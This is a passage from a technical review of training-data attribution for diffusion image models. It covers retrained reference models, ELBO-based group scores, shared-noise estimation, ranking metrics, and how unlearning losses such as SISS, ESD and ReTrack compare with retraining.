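*MAGIC* (2025) instead holds the random choices fixed and examines how one particular model would have changed with different data. To do this for a missing group, researchers could keep the images in their original order and give the removed ones zero weight in the loss. Reusing the seed alone would not be enough, because removing images changes which of the others end up in the same batch. Results from this method would apply to one training run and might not hold for others.

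Earlier work also repeats training runs. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) reports that random starting weights and batches change even the effects measured by retraining, and it recommends checking this variation before trusting a score. The tests in *dattri* (2024), a software library for data attribution, include error bars, most of them short, from small classifiers trained with five seeds. A second set of style reference models would take about 43 hours on one H100, so the check is also practical for image generators of this size.

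### How reproducible diffusion models are

There is good evidence that separately trained diffusion models generate similar pictures from the same starting noise. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared seven CIFAR-10 models with different designs and training methods. Each pair of models generated pictures from the same 10,000 noise samples, using samplers that add no further randomness. A network for detecting copied images then scored how similar the two models' pictures were. Even for the least similar pair of models, about 70% of the picture pairs passed a strict similarity threshold.

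In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) removed about 40% of the training images at random and retrained from scratch. From the same starting noise, the new models also produced images very similar to the original model's. On CIFAR-10, most pairs scored between 0.8 and 1 on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. The researchers ran the procedure six times with different seeds and used random removal as the baseline that an attribution method must beat.

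Random removal is very different from removing a group, though. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, explain why with a simplified model that can use only linear operations to remove noise. If $x$ is an image with added noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the best linear estimate of the clean image is

$$\mu + \Sigma\,(\Sigma + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

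Here $\mu$ is the average training image, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which measures how pixel values vary together. The estimate depends on the training data only through $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. Two random halves of a large data set have nearly the same average and covariance, so they give nearly the same linear model.

Real networks partly followed this pattern. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan trained networks on two separate sets of 30,000 faces, and the networks generated similar pictures from the same noise. When they instead divided the data so that the two parts had different averages or variances, the pictures were much less alike. The linear model explains these results only partly, because pictures closer to its predictions were just slightly more consistent between networks (a correlation of 0.24).

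Removing every ship from CIFAR-10 would probably change the average and covariance much more than removing the same number of random images. The finding by Serrà and colleagues therefore suggests that retraining alone changes pictures little, not that groups have little influence. A large change after removing a group is then easier to attribute to that group.

Starting from a shared checkpoint does not guarantee more reproducible results. Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model on CIFAR-100, a related set of photographs, then fine-tuned only its attention layers on subsets of CIFAR-10. This gave less reproducible pictures than training from scratch when the subsets were small, and made little difference when they were large. Murata and colleagues fine-tuned the whole noise-predicting network, so the seed noise in their style models has to be measured separately.

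Models with different ELBOs can also generate similar pictures. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) describes two models trained on separate sets of 100,000 celebrity photographs. They produced similar faces when they started from heavy noise, but their outputs diverged when the input was a photograph with only a little noise. The ELBO includes these low-noise steps and gives them more weight than the usual training loss does. Two reference models could therefore generate almost the same rabbit but give different group scores.

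In *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024) measured losses directly, which is closer to what a group score uses. They retrained a model of 118,287 captioned photographs without 500, 1,000 or 4,000 random images, training ten models for each number. The average loss on pictures generated by the original model rose by 0.0035 in all three cases. Removing the 500 images that their attribution method ranked highest for a picture raised the loss on that picture by 0.0056.

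Since removing eight times as many random images made no difference, the increase of 0.0035 probably has little to do with the missing data. Seed noise may contribute, and so may small differences in training, because the original model came from another research team. The comparison is also probably biased toward the original model, which generated the test pictures and may fit them better than any retrained model would.

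The same bias could affect the group scores in the GUDA experiments, because the full model generated those pictures too. Murata and colleagues interpret a positive score as a sign that the group contributed, but a model retrained on all the data with a new seed might also give the pictures a lower ELBO, and so a positive score. Training one such model would show what score to expect when no group is missing. Subtracting that score would not change the rankings, since the full model's ELBO is the same for every group, but anyone using the size of the scores to divide payments would need to do it.

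### A checklist for reference models

These questions help in judging any comparison with retrained models:

1. Which images did each reference model leave out? If groups overlap, what happened to the images they share?
2. Did all the models get the same number of weight updates, including those for large and small groups?
3. Did training start from random weights or a checkpoint? If it was a checkpoint, could its earlier training data have included similar material?
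4. Do the prompts name the missing group, so that an unfamiliar word could account for part of the score?
5. How many seeds did the researchers use for each group, and how often do two reference sets name the same top group?
6. What score results from retraining on all the data with a new seed?
7. If the researchers offer evidence of reproducibility, does it concern the ELBO or only the appearance of the pictures?

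## Measuring what a missing group changes

Once the full model and the reference models exist, the comparison needs a number for each missing group. For a picture $x$ generated from a prompt $c$, Murata and colleagues define the score of group $k$ as

$$s_k(x,c) = \mathrm{ELBO}(x\mid c;\,\theta_{\text{full}}) - \mathrm{ELBO}(x\mid c;\,\theta_{-k}).$$

Here $\theta_{\text{full}}$ are the full model's weights and $\theta_{-k}$ are the weights of the model trained without group $k$. The CIFAR-10 models use no prompts, so $c$ drops out.

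A positive score means the picture fits the full model better than the model without the group, which suggests that the group's images contributed to the picture. Murata and colleagues read a score near or below zero as little influence. A negative score strictly means the picture fits better without the group, but clearly negative scores are probably rare. Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024) compared the predicted and actual effects of removing training images in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*. Influence functions often predicted that the loss on a generated picture would fall, but it mostly rose after retraining.

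The ELBO is on a logarithmic scale, so a score of 8 means that the bound on the picture's probability falls by a factor of $e^8$, or about 3,000. An image contains thousands of numbers, so tiny changes in how well the model predicts each one can add up to a drop this large.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that the most natural quantity to track is the probability of generating the picture. To study copyright, for example, one might ask whether removing certain works would make the picture much less likely. Since this probability is hard to compute, they consider three substitutes: the ELBO, the ordinary training loss on the picture, and the probability of the exact sequence of denoising steps that produced it. The last can be computed only if those steps were saved, while the ELBO needs only the picture and its prompt.

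### Estimating the ELBO

Write $q(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, x_0)$ for the denoising step calculated with knowledge of the clean picture $x_0$, and $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)$ for the model's own step. Apart from a constant that is the same for every model, and a slightly different term for the last step, the ELBO is minus the sum of the KL divergences between them:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(x_0\mid c;\theta) = \text{constant} - \sum_{t}\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,x_0)\,\Vert\,p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\big)\right].$$

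Both steps are Gaussian distributions. If they have the same variance, the KL divergence depends only on the distance between their means, which in turn depends only on the error in the predicted noise. Each term is then the familiar squared error multiplied by a weight $w_t$ that the noise schedule determines. The group score becomes

$$s_k(x,c) = \sum_t w_t\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_{-k}(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{full}}(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2\right],$$

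where $\epsilon_{-k}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{full}}$ are the two models' noise predictions. In other words, the score is the additional prediction error that comes from leaving the group out.

The CIFAR-10 models in this experiment use 4,000 noise levels. Murata and colleagues evaluate every tenth one, so one ELBO takes 400 noise predictions. Scoring a picture with all eleven models requires 4,400 predictions, which take about 1.6 seconds on an H100. They also use every tenth level for the styles, or about 100 predictions per model. Skipping levels shrinks the sum by about the same factor for every model, so it should hardly affect the ranking.

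For the styles, Murata and colleagues calculate the ELBO for the compressed image only. The step that turns it back into pixels is the same in every model, so leaving it out does not affect the score.

Classifier-free guidance causes a less obvious mismatch. Murata and colleagues generated the style pictures with this common technique, which exaggerates the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt. The ELBO formula uses the ordinary prediction with the prompt, so it measures how well a picture fits a somewhat different process from the one that produced it.

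### Why every model needs the same noise

A group score is a small difference between two large numbers. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (Song, Murray and colleagues, 2021) reports a best result of 2.83 bits per pixel value on CIFAR-10. Each image has 3,072 values, so its log-probability is around −6,000 in natural units. A group score of 8 would be about 0.1% of that magnitude.

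The noise added to the picture is random, and some noise is much harder to predict. A model given harder noise will have a worse-looking ELBO for that reason alone. Drawing the noise once for each level and giving every model the same noised pictures avoids this. The difference between two identical models is then exactly zero, rather than the random number that separate noise would produce.

The benefit depends on how closely the models' errors vary together. Suppose that the estimated error of each model has standard deviation $s$, and that the two errors have correlation $r$. The variance of the difference is

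$$2s^2(1-r).$$

With separate noise, $r$ is zero. If shared noise raises it to 0.99, the standard deviation of the difference falls to a tenth. Separate noise would need a hundred times as many samples to reach the same precision.

*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023) reports the same problem in a related task. Its method classifies a picture by choosing the label that gives the smallest error in predicted noise. When each label had its own noise samples, even thousands of them were not enough to distinguish the classes reliably. Using one fixed set of noise levels and noise for all the labels made the comparison much more accurate.

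Serrà and colleagues measured how much shared noise matters for attribution. Their method unlearns a generated picture and then measures how much the loss changes on each training image. To test the resulting scores, they removed the highest-scoring images, retrained the model, and generated the picture again from the same starting noise. They report the chance that this new picture differs more from the original than one from a model retrained after images were removed at random. A value of 0.5 means the scores are no better than random.

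On COCO, a set of captioned photographs, the average was 0.757 with shared noise and 0.614 without it. This reported 19% drop was the largest from any of the nine design changes tested. Random choice would give 0.5, so the method lost more than half of its advantage over chance. The experiment scored single training images, so the size of the drop may differ for group scores, but those also depend on small differences between losses.

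In the GUDA experiments, all the models share the same noise, with one noise sample per level for the styles. Sharing the noise removes most of the random error from the comparison between models, but it has no effect on seed noise.

### Comparing two rankings

Sorting the groups by score gives a ranking for each picture. Murata and colleagues compare a method's ranking with that of the reference models in six ways and average the results over all the pictures:

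- Top-1 agreement is 1 if both rankings have the same group in first place, and 0 otherwise.
- Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) takes the reference models' top group and finds its position in the method's ranking. First place counts as 1, second as 1/2, third as 1/3, and so on.
- NDCG@3, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain, gives points for the method's first three choices. Groups that the reference models rank higher earn more points, and points count for less in second and third place.
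- Top-3 overlap is the share of groups that the two top threes have in common, regardless of order.
- Rank-biased overlap (RBO) compares the top one, the top two, the top three and so on down the list, with decreasing weight.
- Spearman correlation compares all the positions and gives them equal weight.

In a hypothetical example, the reference models rank the ten CIFAR-10 classes for a picture of a truck as truck, automobile, ship, airplane, horse, dog, deer, cat, bird, frog. One method swaps truck with automobile and ship with airplane but ranks the other six correctly. Another puts truck first but reverses the order of the other nine.

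For NDCG@3, a group that the reference models put in position $r$ out of $N$ is worth $2^{N+1-r}-1$ points. With ten groups, the first four are worth 1023, 511, 255 and 127. The method's second choice counts for its points divided by $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$, and its third for its points divided by 2. The near miss therefore scores

$$\frac{511 + 1023/1.585 + 127/2}{1023 + 511/1.585 + 255/2} \approx 0.83.$$

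The score depends mostly on the top group. A method that swaps only the first two groups scores about 0.87, and one that gets the first group right but then chooses the two worst groups still scores 0.70.

The formula for RBO is

$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{N}p^{\,d-1}X_d,$$

where $X_d$ is the share of groups that the two top-$d$ lists have in common, and $p$ is 0.9. For the near miss, $X_1$ is 0, $X_2$ is 1, $X_3$ is 2/3, and all the later values are 1. The result is 0.52. Because the list ends after $N$ groups, even a perfect ranking scores only $1-0.9^N$. That is 0.65 for ten groups and 0.81 for sixteen.

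Spearman correlation uses the difference $\delta$ between a group's two positions:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum \delta^2}{N(N^2-1)}.$$

In the near miss, four classes are each one place off, so the result is $1 - 24/990$, or 0.98.

The table gives all six results for the two invented rankings, along with the averages that random rankings would produce.

| Measure | Near miss | Truck first, rest reversed | Chance, 10 groups | Chance, 16 groups |
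|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.0625 |
| MRR | 0.50 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| NDCG@3 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Top-3 overlap | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| RBO | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Spearman | 0.98 | −0.45 | 0 | 0 |

The chance level is $1/N$ for Top-1 and $3/N$ for Top-3 overlap. For RBO, two random top-$d$ lists share a fraction $d/N$ of their groups on average, and putting this into the formula gives chance levels of 0.30 and 0.32. GUDA's RBO of about 0.42 on CIFAR-10 is therefore only a third of the way from chance to a perfect ranking.

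Murata and colleagues emphasize measures that focus on the top of the list, because users mostly want to know which groups mattered most. This is reasonable, especially since the lower groups' scores may be so close that their order is mostly noise. But Top-1 agreement has a similar problem when the first two groups are almost tied. If the highest reference score is 12, choosing a group with a score of 11.9 counts as a complete failure, just like choosing one with a score of zero.

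The same MRR can also result from very different rankings. A value of 0.5 could mean that the right group always comes second, or that it comes first for almost half the pictures and near the bottom for the rest.

None of the six measures tests whether the scores are the right size. A method whose scores were all ten times too large would still get a perfect result if their order was right.

The NDCG@3 figures for the styles also don't fit the published formula. The weakest method in that experiment found the top style less often than chance, and its MRR of 0.214 was almost exactly chance. Its NDCG@3 should therefore have been near 0.18, but the reported value is 0.588. If a group's points fell evenly from 16 to 1 instead of halving at each place, a random ranking would score about 0.56, so the calculation probably used points like these. This means the NDCG@3 values for the styles can't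 be compared with those for CIFAR-10.

### The gap between the ELBO and the log-probability

The ELBO is only a lower bound, and its distance from the true log-probability can differ between models. Write $\Delta_k$ for this distance under the model without group $k$, and $\Delta_{\text{full}}$ for the distance under the full model. Both are KL divergences, so neither can be negative. Since $\log p = \mathrm{ELBO} + \Delta$ for each model, subtracting gives

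$$\log p_{\text{full}}(x) - \log p_{-k}(x) = s_k(x) - (\Delta_k - \Delta_{\text{full}}).$$

If removing a group widens the gap, the group score is larger than the true drop in log-probability.

This can reverse a ranking. In the invented example of the watercolor rabbits, the ELBO was −1,000 under the full model, −1,008 without Blue Blooming and −1,012 without Cold Warm. If the gaps between the ELBO and the log-probability are 10, 13 and 18, the log-probabilities are −990, −995 and −994. Cold Warm has the higher group score (12, compared with 8 for Blue Blooming), but removing Blue Blooming lowers the log-probability more (by 5, compared with 4 for Cold Warm).

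Song and colleagues show that the gap disappears on average if the network's predictions at all noise levels are exactly right for some single distribution of images and the starting noise matches too. Real networks only approximate this. Unlearning might widen the gap if it changes the predictions at some noise levels but not others, and it could do so more for one group than for another.

To check how much this matters, Murata and colleagues calculated log-probabilities for the CIFAR-10 pictures in a different way, which *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) describes. Every diffusion model has a deterministic version, called the probability-flow ODE, that adds no fresh noise during generation. Each picture then corresponds to exactly one starting noise. Running the process backward from the picture finds that noise, whose probability is easy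 to calculate. The remaining step is to correct for how much the process stretches or compresses the space around the picture along the way:

$$\log p_0(x(0)) = \log p_T(x(T)) + \int_0^T \nabla\cdot \tilde f_\theta(x(t),t)\,dt.$$

The function $\tilde f_\theta$ gives the direction and speed at which the image changes, and its divergence $\nabla\cdot\tilde f_\theta$ is the rate at which this motion expands volume around the image. Computing the divergence exactly is slow for an image with thousands of values, so the program estimates it with random vectors.

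Random error was a problem here too. In Murata and colleagues' first attempt, it was large enough to change the sign of some of the differences between models. They then gave every model the same batches of pictures and the same random vectors, and averaged five repetitions.

Across all pictures and classes, the group scores and the differences in log-probability had a Pearson correlation of 0.820 and a Spearman correlation of 0.735. These figures partly reflect differences between pictures, which do not help rank the groups for any one picture. The two measures gave the same top class for 68.3% of the pictures, which is a more relevant result. For the other 650 or so pictures, they gave different top classes, even though the retrained models were the same.

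This is lower than the 72.7% agreement between GUDA and the reference models when both use the ELBO. On CIFAR-10, switching from the ELBO to the ODE calculation therefore changes the top class slightly more often than replacing the retrained models with unlearned ones does.

The ODE result is not necessarily better, however. As Song and colleagues explain, the ELBO is a bound for the model that generates pictures with fresh noise at each step, while the ODE gives the probability under the deterministic version. The two versions coincide under the same ideal conditions that close the gap. Murata and colleagues generated the CIFAR-10 pictures with fresh noise, so the ELBO refers to the process that produced them. The ODE calculation also has numerical errors. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) notes that such likelihoods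 are usually approximate, because both the network and the numerical solution are approximate.

Murata and colleagues also evaluated the attribution methods against the reference models' log-probabilities. The table compares GUDA with three alternatives. DAS, from *Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024), and D-TRAK use gradients to score single training images, and the scores are then combined by class. The third uses CLIP, a network that represents images as vectors, to measure how similar an image is to each class.

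| Method | Top-1 | NDCG@3 | Top-3 overlap | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 0.645 | 0.618 | 0.435 | 0.187 |
| DAS | 0.639 | 0.630 | 0.459 | 0.236 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.588 | 0.599 | 0.445 | 0.204 |
| D-TRAK | 0.566 | 0.610 | 0.462 | 0.260 |

GUDA still has the highest Top-1 agreement, but its lead over DAS is only about 12 of the 2,048 pictures, probably too few to tell which is better. It is now the worst of the four on Top-3 overlap and Spearman correlation. With the ELBO as the standard, it had the best Top-3 overlap and a Spearman correlation of 0.265, almost the same as DAS's 0.267.

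One possible reason is that GUDA's scores and the ELBO reference scores use the same formula and the same noise, so they may share errors that make them agree more closely, especially on the less influential classes, where the true differences are small. Murata and colleagues conclude that the ELBO is reliable for finding the main group but coarser for ranking the rest. The figures support the claim about ranking better than the claim about the main group, since the two measures give different main groups for almost a third of the pictures.

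Mlodozeniec and colleagues raise a different doubt about likelihoods. They trained models on different random halves of a data set. When the halves were large enough, a generated picture had almost the same log-probability, ELBO and training loss under all of the models. If likelihoods barely change when data is missing, they may not be very useful for attribution.

A random half still contains images from every group, though, and what counts as "almost the same" depends on the comparison. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that switching models very rarely changed which of two pictures was more likely. Group scores compare models on a single picture, where much smaller differences can decide the ranking.

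### Regenerating the picture instead

A more direct test is to run the retrained model from the same starting noise and see whether the picture changes. Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) tested their attribution method this way on CIFAR-10 in *The Journey, Not the Destination*. They removed the training images with the highest attribution scores for a picture, retrained the model, generated the picture again and measured the distance between the old and new pixels, averaged over 60 pictures. A large change suggests that the missing images mattered, since removing random images changes pictures little.

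Later studies used the test with small variations. *Diffusion Attribution Score* and *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) remove the 1,000 highest-scoring images and compare 60 pictures by pixel distance and CLIP similarity. Wang and colleagues report the change in the regenerated picture and the increase in loss.

Regeneration shows a visible change and avoids the gap between the ELBO and the log-probability. But it requires the original starting noise, which may be unknown for a picture found online, while the ELBO can be calculated for any picture.

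The result also depends on how one measures similarity. If the retrained model draws the same rabbit a little further to the left, the pixel distance may be large even though little of interest has changed. Serrà and colleagues used four similarity measures, and on COCO the best attribution method depended on the measure. On LPIPS, which is designed to match human judgments, their method scored 0.799 and a simple method based on the image network DINOv2 scored 0.710. On CLIP similarity, the order was reversed, with 0.715 for their method and 0.766 for the simple one.

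A single starting noise is also a narrow test. After retraining, that noise may lead to a different picture while another noise leads to the original, so the model can still produce the original, perhaps as often as before. The log-probability covers all possible starting noises, so it comes closer to measuring how likely the picture would have been without the group.

Georgiev and colleagues also tested the effect across a range of possible pictures. They started from a partly denoised picture with 400 of 1,000 steps left and completed it 5,000 times with the original model. They then repeated this using the retrained model for the first 100 of those steps, and measured the difference between the two sets with FID. This takes thousands of generated images for each picture under study, so the ELBO is much more practical for ranking many groups.

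### Influence at different noise levels

Both the ELBO and a similarity score reduce a group's influence to one number. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* that this hides when the influence occurs and what it affects. In their example of a generated watercolor dog, one training image may have contributed mainly to the dog and another mainly to the style, yet both could receive the same score.

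Georgiev and colleagues show that timing during generation can matter. They stopped the generation of a horse picture at various steps, completed the picture many times from each, and used a classifier to count how many of the completed pictures showed a horse. Most of the increase in that count came between steps 650 and 500, counting down from 1,000. They also found that the same training image can make a picture more likely at early steps and less likely at later ones, so these effects partly cancel when added up over all steps.

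The ELBO's extra weight on low noise levels also emphasizes fine detail. Serrà and colleagues instead focused their scores on layout and color by taking the noise levels from the generation process and leaving out the last 30%. Including those last levels reduced performance by 1.6%, and using the noise levels from training reduced it by 5.3%.

Group scores could include some of this information without extra computation. The ELBO is a sum over noise levels, so researchers could report separate totals for high, medium and low noise. These might show, for instance, that Blue Blooming affects a picture's texture and Cold Warm affects its composition. Murata and colleagues report only the overall total.

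Zhang and colleagues score training images using the model's internal activations instead of a likelihood. They run the model on the same noised picture with two prompts that differ in one respect, such as style, and record how the activations differ at each step. Training images with a similar pattern of differences get a high score. In one test, they trained a model on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, then had it generate red triangles. Triangles made up 92% of the ten training images ranked highest for shape, compared with 37% for DAS. The test shows that the method can separate shape from color, but not that removing the highest-ranked images would have changed the picture.

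## Removing a group from a model without prompts

Because the CIFAR-10 model uses no prompts, the only way to unlearn a class is to change the noise the model predicts for noised images. Murata and colleagues do this with a loss that combines a forget term, which removes the influence of the class, and a preservation term, which keeps the model working on everything else.

One way to compare the many proposed forget terms is by the model each would produce if training fully minimized the loss. For attribution, that endpoint should be the reference model. Unlearning runs stop long before they reach it, so a correct endpoint does not guarantee a good match. But with the wrong endpoint, a run can match retraining only if it happens to stop at the right moment.

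### What retraining changes

A small example makes the endpoints easy to compare. Suppose each training image is a single number. The removed image is 0, and the retained images are 0.5 and 1.5. At a noise level with $\bar\alpha_t = 0.75$ and $\sigma_t = 0.5$, the network receives the noised value $x_t = 0.1$. Any of the three images could have produced it, each with a different amount of noise:

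$$\epsilon = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0}{\sigma_t}.$$

The probability of each possibility is proportional to $\exp(-\epsilon^2/2)$, because the noise is Gaussian.

| Image | Noise that gives 0.1 | Probability, all images | Probability, retained images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (removed) | 0.20 | 53.3% | – |
| 0.5 | −0.67 | 43.6% | 93.4% |
| 1.5 | −2.40 | 3.1% | 6.6% |

The ideal prediction is the average of these noises, weighted by their probabilities. It is −0.26 with all three images and −0.78 without the removed one. The estimate of the clean image rises from 0.26 to 0.57, so the model denoises toward the nearest retained image. Ideal unlearning would make this change in the prediction, and the matching change at every other noised value.

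### Where other losses lead

The simplest method is to continue ordinary training on only the retained images. This converges to the correct value, −0.78 in the example, but very slowly. Except at high noise levels, noised versions of the retained images almost never resemble noised versions of the removed ones, so training rarely corrects the predictions that need to change.

Shi and colleagues measured the effect on CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity photographs. They added noise to a removed photograph up to a quarter of the way through the schedule, had the model denoise it, and compared the result with the original using SSCD, a similarity score for detecting copies. The score was 0.88 before unlearning and 0.89 after 40 steps of continued training.

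Gradient ascent, which papers on diffusion models often call NegGrad, increases the error on the removed images. In the example, the removed image's noise is 0.20 and the prediction starts at −0.26, so increasing the error pushes the prediction down. This is the right direction, but the prediction passes −0.78 and keeps falling because squared error has no maximum.

EraseDiff avoids this by giving the removed images a fixed kind of target. In *Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models*, Wu, Le and colleagues (2024) tried two kinds. One, for models with class labels, is the noise the model would predict for a different class. The other, which also works without labels, is random noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

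The best prediction of that random noise is its average, 0.5. In the example, this pulls the prediction up from −0.26, away from the correct value. If the forget term and ordinary training on retained images have equal weight, the prediction ends at 0.11. EraseDiff adjusts the weight at each step so that the update reduces both losses where possible, but its target is unrelated to what a retrained model would predict.

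SISS starts from a loss with the correct endpoint. Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues (2025), in *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, note that if $k$ of $n$ images are removed, the average loss on the retained images is

$$L_{\text{ret}} = \frac{n}{n-k}\,L_{\text{all}} - \frac{k}{n-k}\,L_{\text{rem}},$$

where $L_{\text{all}}$ and $L_{\text{rem}}$ are the average losses on all images and on the removed ones. SISS draws noised pictures from a mixture of both sources and reweights them, so one pass through the network serves both terms. This halves the number of passes without changing the loss.

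To speed up unlearning, Alberti and colleagues then multiply the subtracted term by $1+s$. The result is continued training plus some gradient ascent:

$$L_{\text{ret}} - s\,\frac{k}{n-k}\,L_{\text{rem}}.$$

With $s = 0.1$, the endpoint in the example moves from −0.78 to −0.91. At noised values far enough from the retained images, the ascent term outweighs the other term and there is no endpoint. Alberti and colleagues control this by adjusting $s$ during training to keep the ascent term's gradient about a tenth the size of the other gradient. They prove that the loss on retained images then still falls if the steps are small. This protects image quality, but it does not make the loss on the removed images stop at the level retraining would give.

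ESD, a method for erasing concepts, uses the full model's own predictions to build a target. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) defines it as

$$\epsilon_{\text{full}}(x_t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\text{full}}(x_t, c) - \epsilon_{\text{full}}(x_t)\right].$$

The bracket is the change that the concept $c$ makes to the prediction, and ESD subtracts that change $\eta$ times. This is called negative guidance, and the ideal retrained prediction has the same form. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the noised picture came from the removed group, and $\epsilon_G$ the best prediction for that group alone. Rearranging the weighted average gives

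$$\epsilon_{\text{ret}} = \epsilon_{\text{full}} - \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\left[\epsilon_G - \epsilon_{\text{full}}\right].$$

The correct strength is therefore $\pi/(1-\pi)$, the odds that the picture came from the removed group. These odds are 1.14 in the example and differ for every noised picture, but ESD uses the same strength for all of them. Murata and colleagues found that ESD matched retraining less well than ReTrack. They set ESD's strength to 5 on CIFAR-10, which would give a target of −2.54 in the example.

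### A test that includes a retrained model

Alberti and colleagues tested most of these losses on a problem small enough to allow retraining. They added a picture of a T-shirt to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, so that it made up about 1% of the training data. The trained model generated T-shirts 0.74% of the time. Unlearning the T-shirt then took 100 to 300 steps, compared with 117,500 for the original training.

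The table gives the share of T-shirts among the generated pictures and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the T-shirt, which rises as the model gives it a lower probability. A higher Inception Score means the generated digits are clearer and more varied.

| Model | T-shirts generated | NLL of the T-shirt | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.74% | 1.00 | 9.6 |
| Retrained | 0% | 6.17 | 9.6 |
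| Continued training | 0.04% | 1.19 | 9.5 |
| SISS | 0% | 8.09 | 9.2 |
| EraseDiff | not measured | 12.04 | 5.1 |
| Gradient ascent | not measured | 15.79 | 1.3 |

Continued training almost removes the group, judging by the pictures the model generates, but the NLL moves only about 4% of the way to the retrained value. Group scores depend on likelihood, so using this model would make the T-shirt images appear to have contributed almost nothing to a generated T-shirt.

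SISS raises the NLL 37% more than retraining does. Alberti and colleagues count a higher NLL as stronger unlearning and describe SISS as an improvement on the retrained model in this test, but for attribution the excess is an error.

### How ReTrack redirects the model

ReTrack, which Murata and colleagues adapt for CIFAR-10, keeps the correct target and concentrates training on the noised images where the prediction has to change.

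Ordinary training on retained data picks an image $x_r$ and adds noise to get $x_t$. Drawing them in the opposite order gives the same pairs. First draw a noised picture from $p_{\text{ret}}$, the distribution of all noised retained images, and then draw the image it came from. Given $x_t$, the probability that it came from $x_r$ is

$$w_r(x_t) = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_r\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_t^2\right)}{\sum_{r'}\exp\left(-\lVert x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_{r'}\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_t^2\right)}.$$

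In the example, these weights are the 93.4% and 6.6% in the last column of the first table. Each possible source image implies a different noise, and their weighted average is

$$\bar\epsilon(x_t) = \sum_r w_r(x_t)\,\frac{x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_r}{\sigma_t}.$$

The average squared distance from a prediction to several targets equals its squared distance to their mean, plus a term for how widely the targets are spread. The spread does not depend on the network, so the retained-data loss becomes

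$$L_{\text{ret}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;x_t\sim p_{\text{ret}}}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\bar\epsilon(x_t)\rVert^2\right] + \text{constant}.$$

ReTrack uses the same target but draws $x_t$ by adding noise to the removed images. Writing $p_{\text{rem}}$ for the distribution of those noised pictures, and again leaving out the constant, its forget term is

$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;x_t\sim p_{\text{rem}}}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\bar\epsilon(x_t)\rVert^2\right].$$

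The program adds noise to a picture of a ship and trains the model to denoise it toward a similar picture from another class.

The exact target requires summing over every retained image. The weights fall off exponentially with squared distance, so Shi and colleagues keep only the $K$ retained images nearest to the removed one. They find these neighbors once, before fine-tuning. All the neighbors share one network prediction, so using more of them adds little computation. With only the nearest neighbor, the target in the example is −0.67 instead of −0.78.

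Training only near the removed images can damage the model elsewhere, so Shi and colleagues add the ordinary loss on retained images. Without it, FID in the T-shirt test rose from 2.09 to 14.22.

In the ReTrack paper's experiments, ReTrack removed the target images more fully than SISS, at similar or better image quality. When ten CelebA-HQ faces were unlearned one at a time, the average SSCD score fell from 0.88 to 0.41 with ReTrack and to 0.50 with SISS. For ten CIFAR-10 images, it fell from 0.54 to 0.37 with ReTrack and to 0.45 with SISS. These experiments removed single images, whereas GUDA removes a class of 5,000 images, and they included no comparison with retrained models.

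### The density ratio

Shi and colleagues state as a proposition that their loss, before they limit it to $K$ neighbors, is equivalent to the loss on retained data. The two losses have the same target at every noised picture, but they give the pictures different weights. Drawing from $p_{\text{rem}}$ instead of $p_{\text{ret}}$ leaves the loss unchanged only with a correction for the difference:

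$$L_{\text{ret}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;x_t\sim p_{\text{rem}}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{ret}}(x_t)}{p_{\text{rem}}(x_t)}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\bar\epsilon(x_t)\rVert^2\right] + \text{constant}.$$

The ratio disappears in the published proof because $q_t(x_t)$ stands for two different distributions. Shi and colleagues calculate it from the retained images when they define the weights and from the removed images when they change the sampling. Murata and colleagues include the ratio in their theoretical loss but omit it in practice.

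A network uses the same parameters for all its predictions, so improving one can make another worse, and the ratio affects the compromise. If the network could set its prediction at each noised picture independently, every prediction would reach its own target whatever its weight in the loss, and the ratio would make no difference.

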